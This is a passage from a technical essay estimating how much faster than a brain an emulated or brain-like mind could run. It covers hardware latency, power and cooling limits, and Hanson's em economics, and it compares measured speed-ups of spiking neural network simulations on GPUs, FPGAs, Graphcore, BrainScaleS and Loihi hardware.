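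This is 8,000 times less than the traffic at the synapses, because a spike travels to a distant region only once and then branches out to many synapses there. Cannell could leave out the synapse traffic because his imagined machine stored each synapse in a memristor, a component whose resistance records the strength of the connection. The memristor weights the signal as it passes through, so the machine doesn't have to fetch the strength separately. He acknowledged that the remaining traffic might look insurmountable, but expected optical links to cope with it.

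Cannell pointed out that a fast internet connection would seem like a dial-up modem of the early 1990s to a mind running a million times faster than ours. At 8 gigabits a second, the connection would deliver 8 kilobits for each second the mind experienced.

### One multiplier for every connection

A machine with its own circuit for every synapse also came up in the discussion of a 2024 post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models agreed with the post about existing hardware but thought different hardware could be about a million times faster than neurons. The brain has separate physical parts for every connection and runs at about a kilohertz. A chip could likewise have a separate unit for each connection, to multiply the incoming signal by the connection's strength and add the result to a total.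 If these units ran at the H100's 1.755 GHz, the machine would be one to two million times faster than neurons at 1 to 2 kilohertz.

The engineer calculated that an H100 has 563,818 such units. A model with 175 billion connections would therefore need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

Erdil replied that a machine with 10¹⁵ units would have about 2 billion times the area of an H100, or around 2 square kilometres. A signal would take so long to cross it that a clock shared by the whole machine could run at no more than about 300 kilohertz. That is only 300 times faster than the engineer's figure of 1 kilohertz for the brain. Erdil added that assuming one crossing per clock cycle was optimistic, since the later layers of a network need the results of the earlier ones.

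The engineer's count of multipliers is about double what it should be. NVIDIA's advertised figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. It also counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The engineer divided by two only once, and dividing twice gives about 280,000 multipliers. (By Chips and Cheese's figures, the B200 does have about 600,000, but with twice the silicon.) Erdil's estimate of the area still holds, since 10¹⁵ units at the B200's density would cover 2.6 square kilometres.

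The engineer answered that modern chips don't share a single clock. The machine would have roughly 10,000 dies joined by optical links, and a cluster of dies would handle each layer of the network. This answers the point about a global clock, because each die could run at full speed and wait only for the signals it needs. Another participant objected that the waiting would delay the final result in much the same way.

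However, 10,000 H100-sized dies would be far too few. By the engineer's count, they would hold about 5.6 billion units. Even the 175-billion-connection model would need 310,000 dies, and 10¹⁵ units would need 1.8 billion dies.

In a later comment, the engineer considered a human response that takes 300 milliseconds and passes through at most 187 layers of neurons. If each layer takes 10 clock cycles, a machine needs a 6.25 GHz clock to respond a million times faster. At the H100's actual clock rate, it would respond about 280,000 times faster. But the engineer allowed for only 1 metre of optical fibre along the whole path through the machine. If 2 square kilometres of silicon are divided equally among 187 layers, each layer covers a square about 100 metres on a side. Light takes about 0.34 microseconds to travel that far, even in hollow fibres, where it moves at nearly full speed. Crossing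 all 187 layers takes around 64 microseconds, so the response would be about 5,000 times faster than a person's.

Linking many chips therefore raises Erdil's limit from 300 to several thousand. The machine has to be smaller to get much closer to a million.

### What denser hardware would change

Most of an H100's transistors are outside its multipliers. The chip has nearly 300,000 transistors per multiplier, counting all its caches and control circuits. A synapse that receives spikes can be built without a multiplier, using an adder and a memory that total about 550 transistors. At the H100's transistor density, 100 trillion of these synapses would cover 560 square metres, or a square with 24-metre sides. Light in fibre would cross 24 metres in about 120 nanoseconds, so a 10-millisecond delay could be sped up about 84,000 times.

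Stacking the circuitry in 100 layers would shrink the 560 square metres further, to a block 2.4 metres on a side, and a signal in fibre would cross it in 12 nanoseconds. Erdil conceded that slow clocks might produce so little heat that designers could build upwards, but heat is a much harder problem at high speed. Manufacturers already make flash memory with more than 100 layers, but not fast logic. The estimate leaves out the network that carries spikes between neurons, which could take up more room than the synapses.

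Keeping memory next to the arithmetic circuits would also remove most of the bandwidth problem. One participant in the discussion mentioned Cerebras, which makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, as an example of hardware with drastically lower latency. Cerebras advertises 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory for its 2024 model and a reading speed of 21 petabytes a second, more than 2,000 times as fast as a B200 reads its main memory. Holding 100 trillion one-byte synapses would take about 2,300 of these wafers. Together they could read fast enough for a speed-up of nearly 500,000, compared with 42 for the B200s. The wafers would have a total area of about 105 square metres, and the links between them would still add delays.

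If one sum in the imagined block of 100 layers takes 20 nanoseconds, the longest crossing takes 12, and the signal passes through three links at 16 nanoseconds each, the machine step takes 80 nanoseconds. That is 125,000 times faster than a 10-millisecond neural step. To be a million times faster, the machine would have to fit the sum, the crossing and all the switching into 10 nanoseconds.

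## How much power and cooling would the speed need?

A machine that did each neural step in 10 nanoseconds would also have to get rid of its heat. Every operation in a computer uses some energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The rate at which a machine uses energy is

**power = energy per operation × operations per second**

If the energy per operation stays the same, running a mind twice as fast takes twice the power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient copy running a million times faster would draw about 20 megawatts.

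The copy would need that power for much less time, though. A brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year, about as much as an average American home uses in six days. The copy would use the same amount to live through a year in 31.5 seconds. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year of thought costs $17.50 at either speed. But the higher speed would raise the power density, the heat produced each second per unit of surface or volume.

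The 20-megawatt figure may be too high even for a machine that signals no more efficiently than a brain. Lennie estimates that only 13 percent of the cortex's energy goes to spikes. If the machine had to scale up only that share, it would draw 2.6 megawatts.

### Why faster switching costs more

The energy per operation often rises with speed. Nearly all modern chips use a design called CMOS, in which a transistor switches by charging or discharging the wires and other transistors connected to it. The standard formula for the power this takes is

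**P = a · C · V² · f**

Here C is the total capacitance (how much charge the circuits hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and a is the fraction of the circuits that switch in each cycle. At a fixed voltage, power is proportional to frequency. But a transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster. The maximum frequency is roughly proportional to (V − Vₜ)²/V, where Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on.

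If the threshold voltage is 0.5 volts, raising the supply from 0.75 volts to 1 volt means the chip can run three times as fast. But each switch then takes 78 percent more energy, so the power goes up more than fivefold. When many circuits can share the work, using more of them at a slower speed is more efficient, but this doesn't help with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

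### What current chips would draw

A B200, the data-centre chip from the previous section, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and draws about 1 kilowatt. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient, but not by enough to change the conclusion. To work out how much power a mind would need, we also have to estimate the brain's computing rate. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell suggests 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Most synapses are silent at any moment, and graphics chips are bad at skipping them, so Cannell thinks such a chip might need 10¹⁶ operations a second to match the brain.

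The table uses both numbers and Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10¹⁷. The last row assumes that the chips spend their time reading synapse strengths from main memory, as in the previous section's estimate of 12.5 million chips.

| Work per second of brain time | Power at human speed | Power at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations | 22 W | 22 MW |
| 10¹⁶ operations | 2.2 kW | 2.2 GW |
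| 10¹⁷ operations | 22 kW | 22 GW |
| 10¹⁴ bytes read from main memory | 12.5 kW | 12.5 GW |

The largest AI data centre now operating draws a little under a gigawatt. One mind running a million times faster than ours would need the power of more than two such centres on Cannell's higher figure, and about thirteen if memory is the bottleneck. The 2 billion H100s in the previous section's most pessimistic estimate would draw 1.4 terawatts, or about 40 percent of the world's average electricity generation. These figures assume that adding chips adds speed, but delays between chips would keep the speedup far below a million.

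A thousandfold speed-up looks much easier. It would take 2.2 megawatts on Cannell's higher figure and 12.5 megawatts for the memory traffic. Many existing data centres could supply either amount.

The electricity isn't very expensive even at these efficiencies. At 2.2 kilowatts, a subjective year takes about 19,000 kilowatt-hours and costs $1,900. One commenter on the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought electricity would still be affordable for a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain for the same performance. Such a machine would use 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 an hour.

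### Cannell's case for a slow brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to the link between speed and power, not to low voltage. Neurons work at about 0.07 volts and chips at about 1 volt, but Cannell calculates that transistors at the brain's voltages could still switch millions of times a second, a thousand times faster than the fastest neurons fire.

Cannell thinks the reason is energy. He says the brain uses 10 watts, close to the minimum its operations require. An electronic version with one component per synapse would therefore also need about 10 watts to run at 1 kilohertz, the top firing rate of neurons. It would need 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz.

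A designer with only 10 watts has to choose between a large memory and a fast one. Moving information uses most of the energy, and the amount moved each second depends on how many synapses the machine has and how often it uses them. Running the brain a million times faster on the same power would mean cutting its 100 trillion synapses to 100 million, not many more than a fruit fly has.

Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is the better choice because a mind that learns has to keep what it has learned. People take in about a million bits a second through their senses, or 10¹⁵ bits in a billion seconds (32 years). The brain's roughly 200 trillion synapses, at 5 bits each, also store 10¹⁵ bits. Cannell doubts that this is a coincidence, but it may well be, since people forget nearly everything they see and hear. The trade-off between size and speed holds either way.

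The distance between memory and processor also affects how much power is needed. In a large graphics chip the two are about 3 centimetres apart. Cannell calculates that moving the strengths of all the brain's synapses that far once would take almost 3 kilojoules, so doing it a hundred times a second would take almost 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps each strength at its synapse, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer values over long distances.

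For this reason Cannell expected graphics chips to be better at running many minds than at running one mind quickly. About a thousand chips of that time would have had enough memory for one brain-sized network. They could have run a thousand copies of it at human speed on about a megawatt, because they could use each connection strength they fetched from memory for every copy. Cannell thought such chips couldn't run a single copy a thousand times faster in the near future, though hardware that computes where it stores its data probably could.

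This explains well why evolution produced slow brains, since our ancestors had to get the 10 watts from their food. But it is a weak argument against fast minds in a data centre. By Cannell's own figures, 10 megawatts would run a full-sized memory at a million times the brain's speed.

### Could anything that hot be cooled?

Cannell warns that a brain running at gigahertz speeds would be much hotter than the surface of the Sun. The calculation uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which an object radiates away all the heat it produces:

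**power per unit of surface = σ · T⁴**

T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Cannell puts the brain's output at 10 watts from 0.01 square metres, which gives a temperature of about 364 kelvins, or 91 °C. Temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so a million times more power makes the object about 32 times hotter, or about 11,500 kelvins, compared with about 5,800 kelvins at the Sun's surface.

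The assumed surface area of 0.01 square metres is too small. A sphere with the brain's volume of 1.3 litres has a surface of nearly 0.06 square metres. Using that area lowers the estimated temperature at gigahertz speeds to about 7,400 kelvins, which is still hotter than the Sun's surface.

But the law gives the right temperature only for an object that loses heat solely by radiation. One reader asked why Cannell used it, since neither chips nor brains cool mainly by radiation. Cannell replied that it was meant only to show how hot the brain would get without active cooling. Another reader pointed out that a small machine can pump its heat to a much larger surface elsewhere, just as blood carries heat from the brain to the skin.

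In 1986, Drexler proposed a fast artificial brain built as a water-cooled block that would use 15 megawatts. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 to 90 °C takes 293 kilojoules, so cooling the block would take 51 kilograms of water a second, or about 3 tonnes a minute. That is a manageable flow, roughly what a fire engine can pump. At 10 metres a second, the water would fit through a pipe 8 centimetres wide.

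A reader of *Brain Efficiency* went further and imagined water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, heating up from 0 to 100 °C on the way. That would remove about 400 megawatts of heat. The arithmetic is right, but accelerating the water to that speed would take 5 megawatts, and overcoming friction in fine pipes would take far more.

Getting the heat from the circuits into the water is harder. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. If cooling plates could remove 100 watts per square centimetre, a 20-megawatt machine would need 20 square metres of them. They wouldn't fit in a skull, but the distance limits for a millionfold speed-up allow a machine about 2 metres across, which has plenty of room for twenty plates of one square metre each.

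The table compares power densities, using the core of a typical pressurised-water nuclear reactor as a yardstick.

| Source of heat | Power per litre |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 15 W |
| Rack of 72 current AI chips, drawing about 120 kW | 85 W |
| 20 MW in a sphere 2 metres across | 4.8 kW |
| Reactor core | about 100 kW |
| 2.2 GW in a sphere 2 metres across | 520 kW |
| 20 MW in the volume of a brain | 15 MW |

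If a mind a million times faster than ours were as energy-efficient as the brain, cooling it would take serious but conventional engineering. At the efficiency of current chips, cooling it would be far harder. The machine would produce about five times as much heat per litre as a reactor core, and 7.5 tonnes of water would have to pass through it every second.

### How close is the brain to the physical limits?

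The energy a fast mind needs depends on how much more energy-efficient than a brain a machine can be. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 0.018 electronvolts, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Yudkowsky's heat-based argument for fast minds put the brain about a million times above this limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes a later passage in which he lowered the figure to about half a million, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can send another spike. If a machine could reach the limit, a mind a million times faster than ours would need 40 watts.

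Cannell replies that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what an ordinary computer of its size could achieve. The argument has three parts:

- **Reliability.** A switch that uses only the minimum energy is wrong about half the time. Cannell calculates that it needs about 0.1 electronvolts to get the error rate down to 1 percent, and about 1 electronvolt to be highly reliable.
- **Wiring.** An electrical signal has to pay this cost again for roughly every nanometre it travels. For all the brain's fibres together, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
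- **Synapses.** A synapse does something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision. Doing this with a noisy physical quantity, such as a flow of ions, takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. For the whole brain, this is another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Adding the upper values gives about 2 watts, compared with the 10 that Cannell thinks the brain uses.

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree less than they seem to. Cannell's minimum energy for one synaptic operation, 10,000 electronvolts, is already about half a million times the Landauer limit for one bit. So most of their disagreement is about whether a synapse's job requires 100,000 particles.

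A 2023 reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. A machine can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably and recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires, which have no resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

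Cannell answered that recovering the energy would require reversible computing, a different kind of computer that almost nobody is trying to build. The figure for digital multiplication also leaves out the many switches and wires inside a multiplier. But Cannell conceded that the claim should always have been about "limits for conventional computation". This matters because it makes the limit an engineering one, which engineers can sometimes overcome.

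The person offering the prize wasn't persuaded by the reply. According to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the reply had replaced the original claim with a much weaker one, that exotic reversible computers might beat Cannell's limits.

Other objections apply even to conventional computers. A physicist commenting on *Brain Efficiency* calculated a wire's energy from its capacitance and got 70 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per millimetre at 1 volt, close to Cannell's 100. But this energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it would be 0.7 femtojoules per millimetre, whereas Cannell's rule gives 10. Cannell replied that sending a signal reliably along each short stretch of wire takes a minimum amount of energy, so designers can't lower the voltage indefinitely.

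Another reader brought up ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres for a few watts at each end, or about 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is a twentieth of Cannell's figure for reliable signals at 1 volt, even though the cable runs at a higher voltage. Cannell replied that thick, well-insulated wires take up too much space for a dense computer. This objection is reasonable for a brain, which has to fit in a skull, but a machine 2 metres across has more room.

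Physicists who study computation also differ in how they judge the brain's energy efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is close to Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the view that the brain uses so much energy that evolution has presumably optimised that use heavily. Wolpert also says that physicists in the field regard reversible computing as a non-starter. Both could be right about the brain, as evolution may have made very efficient use of ions and membranes that are themselves far from the limit.

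A critique in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out another problem with saying how efficient a brain is. The usual estimates of the brain's computing rate measure how much work a computer would need to do to model its mechanisms, not how much computing the brain itself does. A computer is extremely inefficient at imitating a brain, as is a brain at doing a computer's arithmetic.

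The speed argument depends little on who is right about the brain's efficiency. Even if no machine can be more energy-efficient than the brain, a mind a million times faster needs 20 megawatts, a small fraction of what one large data centre uses. Efficiency matters much more for how many such minds there could be.

### Is the brain underclocked?

In the online dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand operations, one defender argued from power density. By their rough estimate, chips produce about 10,000 times more heat for their size than brains do. Chip designers have pushed clock speeds and heat close to what their materials can stand, while biology has kept the brain far below that point. On this argument, the brain is "massively underclocked", like a processor set to run well below its top speed, and a machine that could run the brain's algorithms could run them much faster.

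The factor of 10,000 is about right for a bare chip. An H100 gives off about 2,500 times as much heat per unit of surface as a brain, and about 70,000 times as much per unit of volume. But a chip can't work without its memory, cooling and power supply, and the rack of 72 chips produces only about six times as much heat per litre as a brain.

Heat alone is also a poor measure of thinking speed. To get from power density to speed, we have to divide by the ratio of the machine's energy per operation to the brain's. If a chip needs 2.2 kilowatts to do what a brain does with 20 watts, it uses 110 times as much energy for the same work. A machine with 10,000 times the brain's power density would then think about 90 times faster than a brain of the same volume.

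The argument shows that the brain's speed isn't a physical maximum. It is much weaker as independent support for a 10,000-fold speed-up, because it reaches that figure only by assuming that chips think as efficiently as brains.

### Which speeds would people pay for?

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes a future economy in which emulated minds, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. An em that thinks twice as fast would cost about twice as much per hour but need half as many hours, so each thought would cost about the same.

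Hanson's reason is that the brain is very parallel and its signals are slow. At human speed, one fast circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the em's speed, its owner can use twice as many circuits and give each one half as many neurons. This stops working when every part of the brain that can run in parallel has its own circuit. After that, only faster circuits help, and those cost more per operation.

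In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that the proportional range might end at about a million times human speed. Beyond it, each extra 1 percent of speed would add more than 1 percent to the cost, and no amount of money would buy more than perhaps a billionfold speed-up. Very slow ems would also cost more per thought, because storing their minds costs money even while they do very little. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports that Hanson asked AI Impacts for estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity for the book. The ratio between those two numbers helps determine how slow an em can get before storage becomes its main expense.

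A million-fold speed-up is optimistic for hardware like today's. The delay in writing to another chip is alone enough to limit the speed-up to 13,000 times, and adding chips can't shorten it. Hanson is describing hardware made specially for emulations, which he also expects to be reversible, so that it uses much less energy than a brain at the same speed.

Reversible circuits waste less energy per operation the more slowly they run. This leads to a neat result about how much an em would spend on electricity. Suppose renting a circuit costs r per second, it does s operations a second, and each operation uses energy (cooling included) that costs e · s. Then

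**cost per operation = r/s + e · s**

Running the circuit faster spreads the hardware rent over more operations but uses more energy for each one. The total cost per operation is lowest when rent and energy cost the same, so Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. But slower circuits also make each machine step longer, so an economy that ran its circuits at the cheapest speed would reach the end of the proportional range sooner.

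In Hanson's book, cooling pipes fill about half the volume of the ems' cities, perhaps bringing in an ice slurry and carrying out nearly boiling water. If half the slurry is ice, each kilogram can absorb about 590 kilojoules, twice as much as in the example of Drexler's block.

Hanson gives several reasons why most ems wouldn't run at the maximum speed, even if a thought costs the same at any speed. An em that controls a machine or a body has to match that machine's or body's natural pace, and a body that suits a mind a thousand times faster than ours would be only a millimetre or two tall. Ems who work together need similar speeds to hold a conversation, so Hanson expects them to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the last.

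Extra speed would help in some jobs. A faster em can out-think the other side in a negotiation, finish an urgent project before a competitor, or do several closely connected tasks alone instead of coordinating with colleagues. Hanson therefore expects managers and some programmers to run faster than other workers, and imagines a firm in which one very fast boss fills a thousand or more management roles. Ems might also speed up for sleep and leisure so they are away from work only briefly.

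The typical em in the book runs at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, ems can talk naturally in virtual reality if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other, so a whole city can work together. For ems running a million times faster than us, the limit would be about 15 metres.

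## How fast have simulated and electronic neurons run?

Nobody has built the machines described in the estimates above, but engineers and neuroscientists have timed many machines running networks of artificial neurons. The speed-up factor of a run is the brain time it covers divided by the time it takes. A program that needs 10 seconds to simulate 1 second of brain activity has a factor of 0.1.

These networks reproduce features of brain activity, such as how often neurons fire, but none of them thinks. Most have synapses that never change strength, so they can't learn. The results show how quickly machines can run something that behaves like brain tissue in a few respects.

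### One square millimetre of cortex

The best evidence comes from a network that many teams have run on different machines. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published it in 2014 as a model of the cortical tissue under one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Its neurons are simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The machines usually update them every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time.

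*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to run this "cortical microcircuit" faster. A run counts only if its firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons match those of a reference simulation. Without that rule, a team could gain speed by being less accurate.

At first, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* describes runs from 2018 on two kinds of machine. A cluster of ordinary processors ran about 2.5 times slower than real time. SpiNNaker, a machine with many small processors designed for spiking networks, ran 20 times slower than real time, partly because its designers had planned for steps of 1 millisecond. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues reached real time on the same type of chip in 2019, mainly by dividing the work differently among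 the processors (*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*).

Graphics chips went from 1.8 times slower than real time in 2018 to 3.7 times faster in 2023. Other teams used FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* reports running at four times real time on an IBM machine with hundreds of FPGAs. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, then reached 20 times real time with a cluster of 35. According to Senk and colleagues, that cluster finishes a whole simulation in less time than ordinary processors spend on communication alone.

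The current record is 22.7 times real time, which Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) achieved with four Graphcore chips in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. Graphcore designed these chips for AI and gave each core its own fast memory, so the simulation never has to wait for a separate memory chip. The four chips have about 5,900 cores in total, or one for every 13 neurons.

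At this speed, each update of the network takes 4.4 microseconds, about 220 times the 20 nanoseconds estimated earlier for a simple neuron with a dedicated circuit. Updating the neurons takes the smallest part of that time, and the rest is spent collecting spikes, sending them and adding their effects to the receiving neurons. Using eight chips instead of four reduced the best speed-up to 15.6.

Many researchers are aiming for a speed-up of 100, which would leave 1 microsecond for each update. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern InfiniBand network and 5 microseconds to cross an older one. On graphics chips, starting programs also takes time. One popular simulator has to launch four small programs on the chip for every update, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Those launches alone limit the speed-up to about ten.

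### Analog chips

The Heidelberg group's analog BrainScaleS chips are much faster. Each circuit's time constant is its capacitance divided by the conductance through which its charge leaks away, so changing both can give a speed-up of 1,000, as in this example with round numbers. A neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A capacitor small enough for hundreds to fit on a chip might have a capacitance of 2 picofarads. With a leak of 200 nanosiemens, its time constant is 10 microseconds. The circuit runs 1,000 times faster because its capacitance is 50 times smaller and its leak is 20 times larger.

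*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) attributes the thousandfold speed to the intrinsic properties of silicon. But the first BrainScaleS system typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, and its users can adjust the factor. Its manufacturing process dates from 1999 and its successor's from 2005, so transistor speed can't explain why the newer chips are ten times slower.

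But these chips hold very few neurons. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512, with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in total. A neuron in the cortical microcircuit has about 3,880 synapses, so it would use 16 of the chip's neuron circuits, and a chip could hold only 32 of them. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the whole microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million chips.

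The first BrainScaleS system fits more neurons by leaving a 20-centimetre silicon wafer uncut. The wafer's 384 chips together have up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used this system to run the cortical microcircuit, but had to shrink the model to 7,712 neurons, a tenth of the original number, and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1 percent of the original number. They strengthened the remaining synapses to compensate, made their signals last longer and replaced the random input from outside with a steady current. The firing rates were still comparable to those in a software simulation of the reduced model.

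The wafer ran this network for more than a year of brain time in 53 minutes. This speed-up of 10,000 excludes the time needed to set up an experiment and read out the results. After a first configuration that takes about a minute, the circuits need only a millisecond to simulate 10 seconds of brain time, but the whole experiment takes about 10 seconds, so short experiments run no faster than real time.

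This overhead would hardly matter to a mind that ran for years, but the mind would still have to communicate with the outside world. In tests with a different network, Schmidt and colleagues recorded spikes from only 30 neurons, because the links off the wafer couldn't carry all the spikes at high firing rates.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe their run as the fastest so far for a network of this complexity, at 162 billion synaptic events per second compared with 19 billion for neuroAIx. These figures measure throughput, and the two machines weren't running the same network. The reduced network produces about 60 times fewer events per second of brain time than the full one.

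### A fly's brain

The microcircuit's connections are random, with probabilities based on measurements. For fruit flies, researchers have mapped the actual wiring of the whole brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated a network with this wiring on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips. The network has 140,000 neurons and about 15 million connections, counting synapses that link the same two neurons as one connection.

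In one test, they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. The chips simulated a second of the resulting activity in 54 milliseconds, or 19 times real-time speed. With time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, this rose to 81 times.

Only about 0.3 percent of the neurons fired in this test. Loihi 2 saves time when neurons are silent, and when Wang and colleagues made all of them fire, the advantage disappeared:

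| Activity in the fly network | Time to simulate 1 second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar test | 0.054 s | 19 |
| Every neuron at 1 Hz | 0.28 s | 3.6 |
| Every neuron at 5 Hz | 0.95 s | 1.1 |
| Every neuron at 40 Hz | 5.8 s | 0.17 |

The quiet test may be realistic, because its neurons fired at an average of about 0.1 Hz, close to Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz for the human cortex.

Wang and colleagues describe their system as orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware. This is true of the sugar test, which took 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, a general-purpose simulator, but at 40 Hz, Loihi 2 was only 2.4 times faster than Brian 2. The researchers turned off spike recording while timing the chips because recording slows the chips considerably.

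*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a larger map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. One inexpensive FPGA took 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, which is 1.15 times as fast as real time. The FPGA updates only 42 neurons at a time, so it goes through about 4,000 groups for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Some very bright images made the network so active that the simulation fell behind real time.

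Ye also had to store extreme values less precisely to fit the network into the FPGA's memory. Only 42 percent of spikes then matched those of the uncompressed version exactly, although the overall pattern of activity hardly changed. It isn't clear whether that would be good enough for an emulation of a particular brain.

### Monkeys, mice and people

Larger networks have run more slowly. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of parts of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 NVIDIA V100 graphics chips, the simulation ran 15 times slower than real time.

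Part of the reason is that each chip simulated more synapses. In 2018, a single V100 ran the microcircuit 1.8 times slower than real time. Each chip in the macaque simulation handled about 2.5 times as many synapses, which alone would make it about 4.6 times slower than real time. The remaining factor of three presumably comes from sending spikes between chips and from differences in software and neural activity.

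The most detailed of the large simulations is a 2025 model of a mouse's whole cortex, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 9 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate, and that such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues report that the model used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, which have 48 cores each, so it ran on about 7 million cores for its 9 million neurons.

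Even this model leaves out learning, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and detailed sensory input, according to Arkhipov. The website of Neulite, the simulator the team used, also describes the neurons as "perisomatic". In such models, the channels that produce spikes are at the cell body and the dendrites are largely passive. The model may therefore lack most of the dendritic amplification that made Beniaguev's neuron hard to imitate.

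Several teams have also built networks as large as a human brain or its main parts. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, lists one with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. The Digital Brain, a Chinese project, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Feng and colleagues' CerebroSim also has 86 billion neurons, with 100 trillion synapses, and saves memory by regenerating synapses when they are needed.

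These projects were mainly attempts to reach a certain size, but CerebroSim also provides some evidence about speed. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network along with the computer, which went from 144 nodes to 18,432, the computing time hardly changed. So a bigger network doesn't have to run slower if the computer grows with it.

Running a network of fixed size on more nodes also made it faster, up to a point. Four times as many nodes made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster. But for a network half that size, the last doubling of the nodes made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the computation no longer took long enough for all the communication between nodes to happen during it. Doubling the hardware for the microcircuit on Graphcore chips slows it down.

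### The speeds compared

Each machine step in the table is the earlier estimate of 10 milliseconds for one stage of cortical processing, divided by the speed-up factor. The microcircuit's power is the energy per synaptic event multiplied by the number of events per second. The Graphcore figure covers only the chips, while most of the others include more of the system. The table omits the human-scale networks because the figures above give their sizes but not their speeds.

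| Network and machine | Neurons | Synapses or connections | Detail | Speed-up factor | Machine step | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced microcircuit, BrainScaleS wafer | 7,712 | 2.4 million | Simple, analog | 10,000 | 1 µs | up to 2 kW |
| One BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | 131,072 | Simple, analog | 1,000 | 10 µs | – |
| Microcircuit, 4 Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 22.7 | 0.44 ms | 290 W |
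| Microcircuit, neuroAIx | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 20 | 0.5 ms | 900 W |
| Fly brain, 12 Loihi 2 chips, sugar test | 140,000 | 15 million | Simple | 19 | 0.54 ms | – |
| Microcircuit, one graphics chip | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 3.7 | 2.7 ms | 260 W |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, one FPGA | 166,700 | 25.6 million | Simple | 1.15 | 8.7 ms | – |
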